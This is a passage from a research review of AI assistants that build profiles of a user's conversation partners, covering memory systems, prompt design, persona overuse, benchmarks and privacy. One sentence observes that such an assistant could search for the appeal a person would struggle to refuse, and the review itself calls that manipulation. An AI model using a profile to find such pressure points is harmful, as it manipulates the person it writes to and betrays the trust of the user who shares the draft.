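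IRIS uses the paragraph to predict what the user will do next, such as which of two replies they would prefer. If the prediction is wrong by more than a set amount, a language model looks for the part of the paragraph responsible and rewrites only that. The approach would suit a partner quite well, because the assistant can always check a prediction against Ben's next message. If it expects him to accept a wine tasting and he declines, it has a reason to recheck his profile.

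To prevent one odd message from changing too much, Wu adds a stability gate. The system converts the old paragraph $P$ and the proposed one $P'$ into vectors (lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings), written $\phi(P)$ and $\phi(P')$, and measures the distance between them:

$$\Delta = 1 - \cos(\phi(P), \phi(P'))$$

It accepts the new paragraph if $\Delta$ is at most 0.15. Otherwise, the model blends the two versions and adopts only part of the change. Every 20 interactions, it also rewrites the paragraph from scratch using the stored observations, so that small edits don't add up to a description that no longer fits those observations.

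The gate measures how much the text has changed, regardless of how much the change matters. Changing "avoids alcohol" to "drinks alcohol" alters one word in a long paragraph, so it may pass easily. But if Ben moves abroad, changes jobs and has a baby, the gate may dilute a correct update. In Wu's pilot study, which used the autobiographies of six historical figures, the personas were slightly more stable without the gate (0.806) than with it (0.749). The pilot therefore gives no evidence that the gate works, though six people are too few to conclude that it does harm.

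#### PGMem: link every entry to its evidence

*PGMem* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from a problem much like the one with Ben's wine. A user says that they enjoy lively pubs, later stops drinking, and then mentions that visiting a pub made it harder not to drink. When the user asks for places to go out, a search finds the old message about enjoying pubs, because its wording is closest to the question. The last message contains the most useful warning, but only for a reader who knows that the user has stopped drinking.

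PGMem stores four kinds of entry as points in a network: the original exchanges, summaries of episodes, temporary *states* and lasting *traits*. "Is taking new tablets" would be a state. A trait should be true of the person "in general". The system extracts states during the conversation but looks for traits less often, once more evidence has accumulated.

Links connect each entry to the exchanges it came from. A language model also compares pairs of entries and decides whether one supports the other, contradicts it, replaces it over time or has nothing to do with it. When the assistant needs information, PGMem finds entries that resemble the question and follows the links outwards. It gives each entry $v$ a validity score

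$$\text{val}(v) = \frac{S + \alpha}{S + C + 2\alpha}$$

where $S$ is the number of retrieved entries that support $v$, directly or through a chain of links, and $C$ is the number that count against it. The constant $\alpha$ prevents a single link from deciding everything. With $\alpha = 1$, an entry with no links scores 0.5, one with three supporters and one opponent scores 0.67, and one with the reverse scores 0.33. By default, validity and relevance to the question each make up half of an entry's final rank.

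The system also marks a state as high priority if ignoring it would make a reply unsafe or clearly wrong, and reserves places for such states even when they do not resemble the question. This partly solves the problem that led SocialMind to load everything. When Ana asks about restaurants, information about Ben's tablets could still reach the model, even though it has little in common with her question.

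The weak point is the model's accuracy in classifying the links, especially the replacements and contradictions that revise a profile. Two of the researchers checked 25 links of each type. The model was right about 80% of the supporting links and 84% of the irrelevant pairs, but only 52% of the replacements and 36% of the contradictions. In one mistake, it labelled feeling proud after reaching the top of a ladder as replacing feeling overwhelmed and needing someone to talk to.

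The researchers used a very small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and a larger one would probably do better. As they argue, a bad link changes the count in the validity score by only one. But PGMem also drops an entry from its answer when it has retrieved a supposed replacement, so one wrong replacement link could hide the tablets altogether.

#### PersonaMem-v2: rewrite one short text

PersonaMem-v2, by Jiang and colleagues, is mainly a dataset of simulated conversations between a chatbot and 1,000 invented users, who rarely state their preferences outright. For example, a user might ask for help with an email that reveals what they eat. The researchers used the data to train a model that keeps everything it learns about a user in a single readable text of at most 2,048 tokens, perhaps three pages.

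The model reads the history in chunks of up to 5,000 tokens. After each chunk, it rewrites the memory:

$$M_i = f(C_i, M_{i-1})$$

Here $C_i$ is the new chunk, $M_{i-1}$ is the previous memory and $f$ is the language model. A history of 32,000 tokens takes eight rounds. The model then answers a question about the user from the final memory alone, without having seen the question while writing it. Over many attempts, reinforcement learning teaches the model what to write down by rewarding it when the answer suits the user and giving every rewrite of the memory the same reward.

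The result is a text that a person can read in a few minutes and correct. One published extract mentions cooking, photography and spring walks, along with a pollen allergy that makes the user avoid grassy areas. But each rewrite sees only the previous memory and the new chunk, so the model cannot recover anything it has left out. What it learns to keep also depends on the training questions, which concern the user's own preferences. A developer who wanted it to remember Ben's tablets would need to train it on questions about partners as well.

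#### One message, five results

The differences between the methods show when a person's circumstances change. Suppose a developer has adapted each method to profile Ben, and he says, "Tablets are finished, pint on Friday?"

| Method | What it does with "takes new tablets, avoids alcohol" | What it still holds about the tablets |
|---|---|---|
| SocialMind | Deletes it after the conversation, if the model notices the contradiction | Only what the new cue says |
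| SpeakerMem-R1 | Keeps it as an earlier version and links it to the new one | Both versions and the original messages |
| IRIS | Revises the paragraph if it had predicted a refusal, or at the next full rewrite | Older observations, with less weight |
| PGMem | Keeps it and adds a link showing that a newer state has replaced it | Both states and the original messages |
| PersonaMem-v2 | Rewrites the text after the next chunk | Whatever the model chose to keep |

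Keeping the history is better for accuracy because someone can undo a wrong update, but it is worse for Ben's privacy. SpeakerMem-R1 and PGMem would still hold a record of his medication long after it had stopped being relevant to planning dinner, whereas SocialMind's cruder rule would have deleted it. A reasonable compromise is to keep old versions long enough to catch mistakes, and then delete them along with their evidence.

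### What ChatGPT stored about its users

The systems above are research prototypes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines a widely used product, ChatGPT. Eighty regular users requested copies of their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them to the study. The 2,050 saved memories it analyzes came from 65 of them. All four of the study's main figures concern what ChatGPT stored about its own users, and the researchers did not count how many memories described a friend, partner or relative.

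They found that ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without a request. They searched the user's message before each memory for terms such as "remember", "store", "save" and "forget", and found them in 84 cases. This search would miss a request in other words, such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian". It may also have missed requests in other languages, since the terms they list are English and more than 60% of the participants lived in Europe. The true share may therefore be somewhat below 96%, but only a great many missed requests would change the conclusion.

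The researchers gave GPT-4o the GDPR's definitions and had it label every memory. It labelled 28% as containing personal data and 7% as belonging to the GDPR's specially protected categories, most often health. Two of the researchers also labelled a random sample of 100 memories. They agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74%, so the 28% figure is approximate. It also seems to rest on a narrow reading of the law, which defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. On that definition, nearly everything in a named person's account would count.

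GPT-4o also found psychological content in 52% of the memories, using seven categories from research on how people understand each other's minds, including emotions, desires, intentions and beliefs. Here the two researchers agreed with the model 93% of the time on the sample they checked. Of these memories, 73% recorded a desire, a category that covers ordinary preferences and goals, so much of the material was less intimate than "psychological content" suggests. Some entries were much more personal, such as one saying that a user feared failure, particularly in major career decisions.

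The last figure, 84% for how well the memories were grounded in what the user had said, is the easiest to misread. It is the average share of words in a memory that also appeared in the full history. When the researchers compared each memory with only the message that triggered it, the average fell to 47%. A longer history has more words, so more matches occur by chance. The history also included earlier memories, so an old mistake could count as support for a new one. And matching words don't guarantee the right meaning, since "Ben is taking tablets" and "Carla is taking tablets" differ by only one word.

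A separate check measured more directly whether the memories were true to the conversation. GPT-4o judged each one against the full history and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. On a sample of 50, the researchers agreed with its ratings about 94% of the time. Some ratings were probably too low because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded.

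ChatGPT sometimes saves memories with weak support. When a user asked for bands like Nirvana, it recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That is a sensible guess, but the request could have been for someone else's playlist. Another user asked ChatGPT to give somebody a more interesting occupation than travel writer and photographer, and it saved a memory that this person was now a creative director at a sustainable fashion brand. The person was apparently a fictional character. An assistant that also profiles the people its user talks to would need to recognize such cases to avoid creating profiles of fictional people.

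## Writing suggestions from two profiles

A language model can use only the parts of Ben's profile that the assistant copies into the prompt. To draft a dinner invitation, the assistant has to choose which entries to use, add them to the prompt with the current conversation, and include instructions for using them.

### Choosing entries and building the prompt

When there is little history, the assistant can include all of it in the prompt. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a tool for seminar organisers. Its drafting prompt contains the past emails with the speaker, details of the seminar and the organiser's earlier invitations.

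An assistant would need to search several years of messages with one contact to find the relevant ones. *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications* (Hong and Li, 2026) presents TRACE, a system that predicts how a user would answer an email. TRACE finds up to three earlier exchanges with the same contact in which the incoming message was worded similarly to the new one. If the contact is new, it searches the user's other correspondence.

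Live conversation rarely contains a ready-made search query. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice assistant for recalling personal memories, includes a prompt that has the model read the recent conversation and write a query only if the user clearly needs a reminder. Otherwise the model returns nothing, as it should for most of what Ben says at dinner.

Retrieval works better for facts about a person than for their communication style. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and Marshall, 2026) profiles how people communicate at work. The researchers decided against retrieval because it favours passages with relevant information and could make the same person sound different from one conversation to the next. Their system instead puts a structured description of the person's style into the prompt. An assistant for Ana could include a description of her style in every prompt and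 retrieve facts about Ben.

A prompt for the invitation might look like this:

```
Task           Write a dinner invitation from Ana to Ben.
Relationship   Close friends, informal.
Ana            Writes short, warm messages and signs off "A x".
               Likes to open a good red for guests.
               Has people round from four while she cooks.
Ben            Is fasting in November. Stated on 3 November.
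               Avoids alcohol because of new tablets. Inferred on 9 November.
Carla          Ben's sister. Has left hospital. Stated by Ben on 12 November.
Conversation   The latest messages between Ana and Ben.
Rules          Use an entry only if it changes what Ana should write.
               Do not mention Ben's health. Do not present a guess as a fact.
```

Without the rules, the model has to guess whether Ana wants it to ask about the tablets or just leave out the wine.

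The layout of the memories also matters a little. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares a plain list of memories with lists grouped by area of life. The best grouping reduced the influence of memories on answers about unrelated areas by an average of 8.8% across seven models. The gain is modest, but grouping takes almost no extra work. It could also backfire for Ben if the assistant files his tablets under health and the model then ignores them when the subject is food.

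### SocialMind's prompt and shortcuts

Yang and colleagues published SocialMind's prompt. The fixed part describes the model's task, which is to help someone during a live conversation. It also includes guidelines on nonverbal cues, such as how far apart friends usually stand, and a few sample suggestions. The rest changes as people talk. It contains the conversation so far, the partner's expressions and gestures, both personas, the weather, the news and four "social factors": the purpose of the exchange (such as a greeting or an apology), the relationship, the formality and the location. Ana can describe the situation beforehand. If she doesn't, the system infers the location by comparing the camera view with stored images.

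The system is prompted to write two or three bullet points and an example sentence in at most 70 words, so that they fit on the display. Reading 70 words takes 21 seconds at the 200 words a minute the researchers cite, but the display can refresh every three seconds. The published suggestions are shorter than the limit, and the system keeps the old suggestion on screen if the partner's latest remark means much the same as the previous one. Even so, Ana might still be reading when Ben expects her to answer.

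To save time, SocialMind stores partners' earlier remarks and the accompanying suggestions in a *cache*. The entries are grouped by the four social factors, so that a remark from a professor in an office does not bring up advice for a friend in a restaurant. If a new remark has a similarity score of at least 0.95 with a stored one, the glasses show the stored suggestion. This takes about 50 milliseconds instead of the usual 2.8 seconds. With 200 stored pairs, the cache could supply suggestions for 36.3% of remarks.

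However, the social factors describe the situation but not who the partner is. If Ben asks "What shall we drink?", the glasses could show advice from an evening with another friend, such as sharing a bottle of red, without checking Ben's profile. A stored suggestion could also bring the other friend's details into the conversation. Caching only suggestions made without anyone's persona would be safer.

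SocialMind also starts drafting before the partner has finished speaking. The glasses send the unfinished sentence to the server every two seconds, and the prompt instructs the model to infer what the partner means. If Ben says, "I'd love to come on Saturday, but", the model may draft a reply to a refusal when he is about to ask whether he can bring Carla. The model drafts again when it has the whole sentence. Most participants in the system's user study found the delay acceptable.

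### Four uses of the partner's profile

An assistant can use Ben's profile to find common ground, avoid a painful topic, match the tone of the friendship or predict how he will react.

SocialMind mainly suggests subjects that both people like, which it finds by comparing their personas. In one published example, it proposes that the user say, "I just finished watching The Batman recently. Have you seen it?" But the partner had already seen the film and recommended it to the user, who had promised to check it out. The model found a shared interest but mixed up the two people's entries, so it attributed the partner's experience to the user and had the user ask the partner about it.

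To avoid a painful topic, a model has to take account of a profile entry without mentioning it, but including Ben's tablets in the prompt makes it possible for the model to bring them up. *HUSH-Bench* (2026) compares assistants' replies with and without access to sensitive history to test whether the assistants raise it uninvited. One precaution is to give the drafting model an instruction, such as "Offer drinks without alcohol", without the reason. The model can then write the invitation without knowing about the tablets, so it can't reveal them.

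Matching tone depends more on how Ana usually writes to Ben than on what Ben is like. TRACE lists the words a user favours with one contact more than with others, and estimates how the user's style with that contact is changing. Hong and Li tested it on 216 emails from eight people at Enron, the collapsed energy company whose emails became public. They compared each generated reply with the real one on 20 style features. The average error was 0.096 with no history, 0.051 with up to three retrieved exchanges and 0.043 with the full system.

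Most of the improvement therefore came from showing the model a few old emails. When Hong and Li replaced the contact's word list with a different contact's, the error rose by only 0.9%, which could easily be chance. Eight users are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the right word list, and the retrieved emails may already have supplied the right wording. Still, a developer who wants Ana's invitation to sound natural should probably start with some of her past messages to Ben.

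Old messages are less helpful when a relationship has just changed. *PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user describe the relationship instead. The email tool suggests relevant factors, such as familiarity and differences in status, and the user can qualify each choice, for example with "We are familiar, but not close enough to discuss personal matters."

*Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers* (2026) uses prompts that give a model a description of a person, or some of that person's earlier answers, and ask it to complete a survey as that person would. An assistant could adapt these prompts to predict Ben's reaction by giving the model his profile and Ana's draft and asking how he would reply. It could then revise the draft if the predicted reply was discouraging. But a survey has a fixed list of options, whereas Ben's reply may depend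 on what else he is doing on Saturday. An assistant could also use this method to find the appeal that Ben would struggle to refuse, which is closer to manipulation than to help.

### Two invitations to Ben

Suppose it is still November. With only Ana's profile, the assistant might write:

> Hey Ben! Dinner at mine on Saturday? Come at four and we can pick at some cheese while I cook. I've been saving a really good red. A x

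With both profiles, it might write:

> Hey Ben! Dinner at mine on Saturday? I was thinking seven, but later is fine too. I'll make us a jug of something with ginger and lime. How's Carla getting on? A x

| Ana's profile alone | Both profiles | Entry that caused the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive at four, with cheese before dinner | Arrive at seven or later, with no snacks | Ben is fasting in November |
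| A really good red | Ginger and lime | Ben avoids alcohol because of new tablets |
| No mention of Carla | "How's Carla getting on?" | Carla has left hospital |

The greeting, the length and the "A x" are the same because they come from Ana's profile. Two of the three entries, Ben's fast and his tablets, change the plan without appearing in the text, so he can accept without explaining them. If the assistant has misunderstood either, the only effect is a slightly later dinner or a soft drink. The question about Carla is riskier. It is kind if she is recovering but painful if she has since got worse, so Ana should check it before she sends it.

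### Forcing in irrelevant entries

The second invitation is good partly because it leaves out other details about Ben. A real profile of him might contain 50 more entries, about his dogs, job and taste in films, and a model given all of them tends to use too many.

*Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (Shin, Lee and Lim, 2026) tested this tendency in four models. Each model played a character described by a list of persona attributes and replied to a partner's message. The researchers varied only the attributes the model received. They calculated an overuse score, which rises towards 1 when a reply includes attributes irrelevant to the partner's message, or too many attributes at once.

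In one set of short conversations, some messages matched none of the character's attributes, so the natural reply was to leave the persona out. On these messages, the average overuse score was 0.598 with no persona, since the models could still pick up personal details from earlier in the conversation. It rose to 0.822 with a single irrelevant attribute and 0.898 with the full list. When a message did match an attribute, the score was 0.753 with only the matching attributes and 0.859 with the full list. The pattern was the same when the models also received the partner's persona, which is closer to Ana and Ben's situation.

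Shin and colleagues suggest that models bring up irrelevant persona details because developers train them to satisfy every condition in a prompt. A model may therefore treat "has a tattoo" as an instruction to mention the tattoo. In one of their examples, the partner asks about knitting, the character's favourite hobby, and the model works a tattoo into the answer. SocialMind's prompt may encourage the same habit, since it calls for suggestions "considering both the user's and conversational partner's persona cues" and has no instruction on when to leave a cue out.

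The obvious remedy is to ask the model to be more careful. The researchers tried having it reason step by step, split the task into smaller ones, or criticise and revise its own reply. They also tried *steering*, which changes the numbers inside the model while it processes the prompt. Their steering method, SCONPOS, runs the model on each conversation twice, once with all the attributes and once with only those that match the topic of the partner's last message. It then averages the difference:

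$$o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - m_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the model's internal state at the end of prompt $i$ with all the attributes, $m_i$ is its state with only the matching ones, and $N$ is the number of conversations. $o$ represents the model's tendency to use every attribute. When the model later writes a reply, the method subtracts $\lambda o$ from the model's internal state at one layer, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction.

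The researchers also wanted a score that penalised replies for using too little of the persona. Their Persona Appropriateness Score (PAS) compares the persona topics in the partner's message with those in the reply, and a higher score means a closer match. These are the results for Llama 3.1, a small open model, on the short conversations:

| Remedy | Overuse (lower is better) | PAS (higher is better) |
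|---|---|---|
| None | 0.917 | 0.049 |
| Reason step by step | 0.867 | 0.128 |
| Split the task | 0.899 | 0.081 |
| Criticise and revise | 0.913 | 0.086 |
| Earlier steering method | 0.830 | 0.224 |
| SCONPOS | 0.743 | 0.301 |

Steering helped most, though a good deal of overuse remained. Human judges also preferred the steered replies for appropriate persona use in 60% to 76% of pairs, depending on the data and the prompting method. PAS agreed only weakly with people's ratings. In a follow-up, three raters scored each reply and barely agreed with each other, so what counts as "appropriate" is probably partly a matter of taste.

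Steering is also unavailable to a developer who uses a commercial model over the internet and can't change its internal state. That developer could filter the entries by topic, as SCONPOS does to make its comparison. But Ana's invitation is about dinner and Ben's tablets are about health, so a filter that matches topics too strictly might remove the most useful entry along with the one about his taste in films. The filter needs an exception for entries like the one about his tablets, similar to PGMem's high-priority states.

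In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in chatbots that remember their users. Some of their 1,700 test questions have nothing to do with the user's history. For example, a keen cook asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Memory systems often retrieved old entries anyway, and the models examined paid more than twice as much attention to the memories as to the question, after allowing for length. Adding memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%, though part of that drop was inevitable because a chatbot without memories cannot overuse them. The remedies the researchers tried improved scores by up to 20%, but the more effective ones also made the chatbots worse at recalling facts when needed.

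Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may be more selective. An assistant can still make the task easier for the model by putting five relevant entries in the prompt instead of 50.

### Revealing, outdated and stereotyped suggestions

A relevant suggestion can still reveal that Ana has had help. In a SocialMind example set at a conference, the user is talking to a professor about computing, and the glasses display the suggestion "By the way, I heard you work on smart health systems." The professor has not mentioned this in the published conversation. The line works if the user remembers hearing it, but if the fact comes only from the database, the user would have no answer if the professor asked who told them.

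*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) measured how often language models playing a chatbot's users asked how it knew something. They asked in 0.9% to 1.4% of messages without memory, and in 1.0% to 9.4% with memory, depending on which model played the user. These simulated users were talking directly to the chatbot, whereas Ben would think he was talking to Ana. He might just be pleased that she remembered a detail, unless he didn't recall telling her about it.

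A suggestion based on an outdated entry can read well even when it no longer fits. If the assistant reuses Ben's profile in May, it may suggest offering him ginger and lime, although he finished his tablets in January. If Ana asks how Carla is getting on, Ben could think she hasn't listened to anything he has said since November. Including each entry's date lets the model suggest a question when an entry is old, such as "What are you drinking these days?", which works whether or not Ben is still on the tablets.

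An assistant may also fill gaps in a profile with assumptions about a group. A model might infer from "is fasting" that Ben is Muslim and plan a meal without pork after sunset. He could equally be an Orthodox Christian, whose fast before Christmas traditionally excludes meat and dairy at any hour, or a man with a blood test on Monday. The second invitation doesn't depend on a guess about his religion, but the food may still be wrong, so it would be sensible to add "Anything you're not eating at the moment?"

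Some systems deliberately treat people as types. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (Aoyama, Chujo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chat in which AI agents rewrite messages between teenagers and people in their eighties, using expressions that suit each generation. PersonaMail lets a user save the settings from a successful email under a label such as "Familiar Senior Academic Mentors" and reuse them for another mentor. Relying on a type is reasonable for a first email to somebody Ana hardly knows, but less so for Ben, whose own messages show what he is like.

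ASPECT scores each person from 1 to 5 on many separate traits, such as talkativeness, instead of sorting people into types. It links the scores to passages from the person's conversations. Even detailed scores can hide differences between settings, since someone may be blunt with colleagues and tactful with managers.

### Showing which entries shaped a draft

An assistant can use Ben's profile silently or show Ana which entries it used. Silent use is quicker and keeps the screen clear, which matters on glasses with room for 70 words. But Ana can't correct an entry she never sees, and if she doesn't know why a suggestion leaves out wine, she may add the red wine back.

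ChatGPT now shows its users some of this information. On 5 May 2026, OpenAI announced "memory sources" for all its consumer plans, according to the release note in Devicebase's *Memory sources and more personalized responses in ChatGPT* (2026). A button under a personalised answer opens a list of the saved memories or past chats used to write it, and the user can correct or delete them. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that memory can also draw on connected apps such as Gmail, so an answer could use something Ben wrote. However, VentureBeat's *GPT-5.5 Instant shows you what it remembered* reported OpenAI's admission that the list may not include every factor that shaped an answer.

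When 20 employees reviewed their ASPECT profiles, the passages linked as evidence helped them spot where the system had misjudged them. But they were checking descriptions of themselves, whereas Ana can check Ben's entries only against his messages and her own memory.

PersonaMail also shows the user its strategy. For an email that cancels a dinner, it might label the excuse "unavoidable circumstance" and offer "detailed explanation" as an alternative. If the user chooses the alternative, PersonaMail rewrites that part of the email. In a study with 16 participants, drafts from PersonaMail scored 5.81 out of 7 for quality, against 4.31 for drafts written with Gemini and Gmail. The study compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the visible strategy contributed.

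Asking the model which entries it used is unreliable, as Muse's made-up explanation showed. A better check is to remove an entry and generate the draft again. If the wine returns to the draft once the entry about the tablets is gone, that entry probably caused the omission. One comparison is not conclusive, because models can write different drafts from the same prompt. Checking every entry this way would be slow, but for an email, an assistant could check just the few entries it put in the prompt.

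Showing the reasons reduces Ben's privacy. A note under the draft that reads "No wine: Ben mentioned new tablets on 9 November" lets Ana catch a mistake, but it also puts his medication on her screen every time she invites him to dinner. With a short label such as "Drink changed because of something Ben told you", and the details one tap away, Ana would know there is a reason without whoever is sitting next to her seeing it.

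## Testing whether the profiles are right and the suggestions better

A developer needs to test separately whether the profile is true and whether it improves what Ana sends, because an accurate profile can still lead to a bad suggestion. The assistant may have recorded Ben's tablets correctly and still spoil Ana's invitation by mentioning them. An inaccurate profile can also be helpful. If the assistant has wrongly recorded that Ben hates wine, it will suggest ginger and lime, which suits him just as well.

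### Tests on invented people

To check whether a profile is right, researchers need to know the truth about the person. The cheapest way is to invent a person, decide what they like, and have a language model write conversations that hint at those preferences.

PersonaMem-v2, by Jiang and colleagues, has 5,000 test questions about its invented chatbot users. In the multiple-choice version, a model reads a user's history and picks one of four reasonable replies to a new request, only one of which suits that user. The researchers discarded questions that a model could answer without the history, so guessing should give a score of about 25%.

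Six OpenAI models from 2025 scored between 37% and 48%. The researchers' own model was far smaller but had been trained on 18,000 similar questions about other users, and it scored 55.2% using only the short memory text it had written. In another version of the test, the models wrote their own replies and GPT-5-Chat judged them. The small model scored 60.7%, but GPT-5-Chat had also supplied rewards during the small model's training, so it may partly have learned to write replies that GPT-5-Chat rates highly.

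Newer models probably score higher. The pattern of errors is more worrying than the average score, because the models did best on people who fit a stereotype. Accuracy was 48.9% when a preference was typical of someone with the user's background, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype. The models were apparently filling gaps with what people of that background usually like. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this, since such guesses are often right for typical users.

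The models scored 17.5% on telling other people's preferences from the user's, which matters most for partners. Guessing among four options would score 25%. Scores varied a lot between models, but the low figure suggests that some were mixing people up rather than guessing.

The test in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Ana and Ben's situation because it covers everyone who speaks. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 51,023 messages, representing a year of group chats at an invented company with 170 employees and five projects. Some of the 2,400 questions are about an employee's writing style, skills or role. For example, the model might have to choose which project update a particular employee would write, where one option uses terse bullet points and another uses formal paragraphs.

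The researchers compared models that read a project's whole history with models that saw only the passages a memory system had retrieved. MemOS had the best average of the four memory systems:

| Model | What it read | Style | Skills | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Whole history | 67.1% | 53.3% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Passages from MemOS | 38.6% | 62.7% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Whole history | 39.2% | 35.5% | 38.3% |
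| GPT-4.1 mini | Passages from MemOS | 29.0% | 32.5% | 48.5% |

Each score has a margin of error of about seven points, so most of the differences in skills and role are uncertain. Gemini's drop in style score is too large to be chance. A few retrieved messages can show that someone knows Java, but they are a poor sample of how that person writes.

Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage because a related model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the chats. Hu and colleagues tried to prevent this by fixing the facts beforehand, so that Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied only the wording. This precaution helps least with the style questions, which depend on wording. But Gemini 3 Flash was also well ahead on the factual questions, so it is probably just a stronger model than the other two.

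Across all the models and memory systems, accuracy fell from 54.5% on questions involving one group chat to 19.7% on questions involving three. An assistant could have the same trouble with Ben if he mentions his tablets to Ana privately, his diet in a group for a friend's birthday and his travel dates in another group.

### Claims without evidence

*CUE-Mem* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,674 questions about 20 invented users who send a chatbot text, pictures and voice messages. For some questions, the history contains too little evidence for an answer, and the correct choice is to say so. A test without such questions can't catch an assistant that makes things up.

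GPT-5.4 mini answered that it couldn't tell in only 16.7% of these cases when it had a full history of things the users had stated or shown openly, compared with 51.6% when it had no history. The history seems to have made the model more likely to make unsupported claims. The effect reversed in histories where the relevant facts appeared only in the background, such as a cat meowing behind a voice message. There the model answered that it couldn't tell in 71.5% of cases with the history and 43.3% without it.

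GPT-5.4 mini's caution about background cues led it to miss answers. On questions that had an answer, it scored 72.4% when the evidence was open and 37.5% when the evidence was in the background. People who read the same written descriptions of the pictures and sounds scored about 83% on both, so the descriptions contained enough evidence to answer most of the questions.

### People judging their own profiles

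Shang and colleagues tested ASPECT, their workplace profiler, on 90 days of meeting transcripts and chats exported by each of 20 employees at one organisation. OpenAI's o1 model used these to rate each employee from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on 92 statements, such as "I always have a lot to say." The employees rated themselves on the same statements, which gave 1,840 pairs of ratings.

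The two ratings were identical in 23.8% of pairs and differed by 1.39 points on average, which is weak agreement on a five-point scale. Random ratings would match 20% of the time. A program that always answered 3 would be off by 1.2 points on average if the employees had used all five ratings equally often.

The profiles did contain some real information, whereas that program's would contain none. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings, calculated for each person and then averaged, was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. The system could partly identify which statements fitted a person best, even when its ratings were too high or too low.

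Much of the error was flattering. The system rated people 1.69 points higher on preciseness than they rated themselves, and 0.40 points lower on verbal aggressiveness. Shang and colleagues point out that people edit their messages at work, which makes almost anyone look precise. The system also gave a low rating when it found no evidence of a trait. That is reasonable for angry outbursts, but not for habits that don't show in text, such as thinking carefully before speaking.

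The employees then reviewed the profiles trait by trait, alongside the evidence. In 411 reviews, they agreed with the profile 141 times and rejected it 142 times. In another 73, they changed their own rating to match the profile's or come closer to it, and in the rest they reached no clear verdict. One employee decided they had underestimated how much they talked. Self-ratings are therefore an imperfect standard. Revised ratings are imperfect too, because people can come to believe a false description when they see a score next to a plausible quotation.

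Some of the mistakes could easily happen with Ben. One employee talked a lot in meetings because they were giving presentations. Another made a sarcastic remark that the system took for sentimentality. A third hosted a meeting, and the system attributed other people's comments to them.

Nobody in the study judged a profile of a colleague. A profile of Ben would probably be less accurate than these because Ana's assistant has only what he writes to her. Of the four tests, only ASPECT used real messages, and it profiled only users:

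| Test | Whose profile | Conversations | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, PersonaMem-v2 | Users | Synthetic | Invented personas |
| Hu and colleagues, group chats | Everyone in the chats | Synthetic | Invented personas |
| Hu and colleagues, CUE-Mem | Users | Synthetic | Invented profiles |
| Shang and colleagues, ASPECT | Users | Real | The users themselves |

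### Why most reports of a rare trait can be false

An assistant can have a high accuracy score and still be wrong most of the time when it reports something unusual. Suppose 5% of people are vegetarian. An assistant detects this in 90% of those who are, and wrongly reports it in 10% of those who aren't. For 1,000 people, the results are:

| | Vegetarian | Not vegetarian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
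| Reported as vegetarian | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not reported | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 reports are true, or 32%. The general formula is

$$\text{share of reports that are true} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

where $p$ is the share of people who have the trait, $s$ is the share of those people whom the assistant detects, and $f$ is the share of everyone else whom it wrongly reports. The false reports outnumber the true ones because there are 19 times as many people who can produce them.

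This assistant is correct for 900 of the 1,000 people, so a developer could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy. An assistant that never reported anyone as vegetarian would be correct for 950. To make nine in ten reports true, the developer would have to cut the share of non-vegetarians wrongly reported as vegetarian from 10% to about 0.5%.

Requiring two independent pieces of evidence raises the share of reports that are true from 32% to 81%, although the assistant then misses 19% of vegetarians instead of 10%. But two messages from Ben are often not independent. If he turns down a burger on Monday and jokes about it on Tuesday, both messages are about the same refusal and count as only one piece of evidence.

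The same assistant can also be much less reliable for some groups than for others, even if its error rates are the same in each. In a group where 20% of people are vegetarian, 69% of its reports that someone is vegetarian would be true, compared with 32% in a group where 5% are. A wrong guess about Ben's diet does little harm, but the same arithmetic applies to the more serious inferences about health or religion in the next section.

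### What the partner's persona added in 2021

Researchers had asked whether a partner's profile improves replies before current language models existed. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Partner Matters!*, used the role-played conversations in PersonaChat. At each turn, a model had to pick the reply that the speaker really gave from 20 candidates, so guessing would score 5%. These are the results for their best model:

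| What the model had besides the conversation | Correct replies |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.7% |
| The partner's persona | 71.2% |
| The speaker's own persona | 84.3% |

The speaker's persona helped a lot, but the partner's hardly helped at all. In the simplest of the three models tested, adding the partner's persona usually made the results slightly worse. The pattern was similar when a model wrote replies instead of choosing them. Its score for overlap with the real reply was 3.54 without personas, 3.65 with the partner's and 4.50 with the speaker's.

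This is weaker evidence against partner profiles than it looks. The speakers in PersonaChat were strangers who saw only their own character's description, so when they replied, all they knew about their partner was what the partner had already told them. The test also rewards a model for predicting what somebody said, whether or not it was a good thing to say. If Ana forgot about the tablets and offered Ben a bottle of red wine, a model that predicted the offer would score well.

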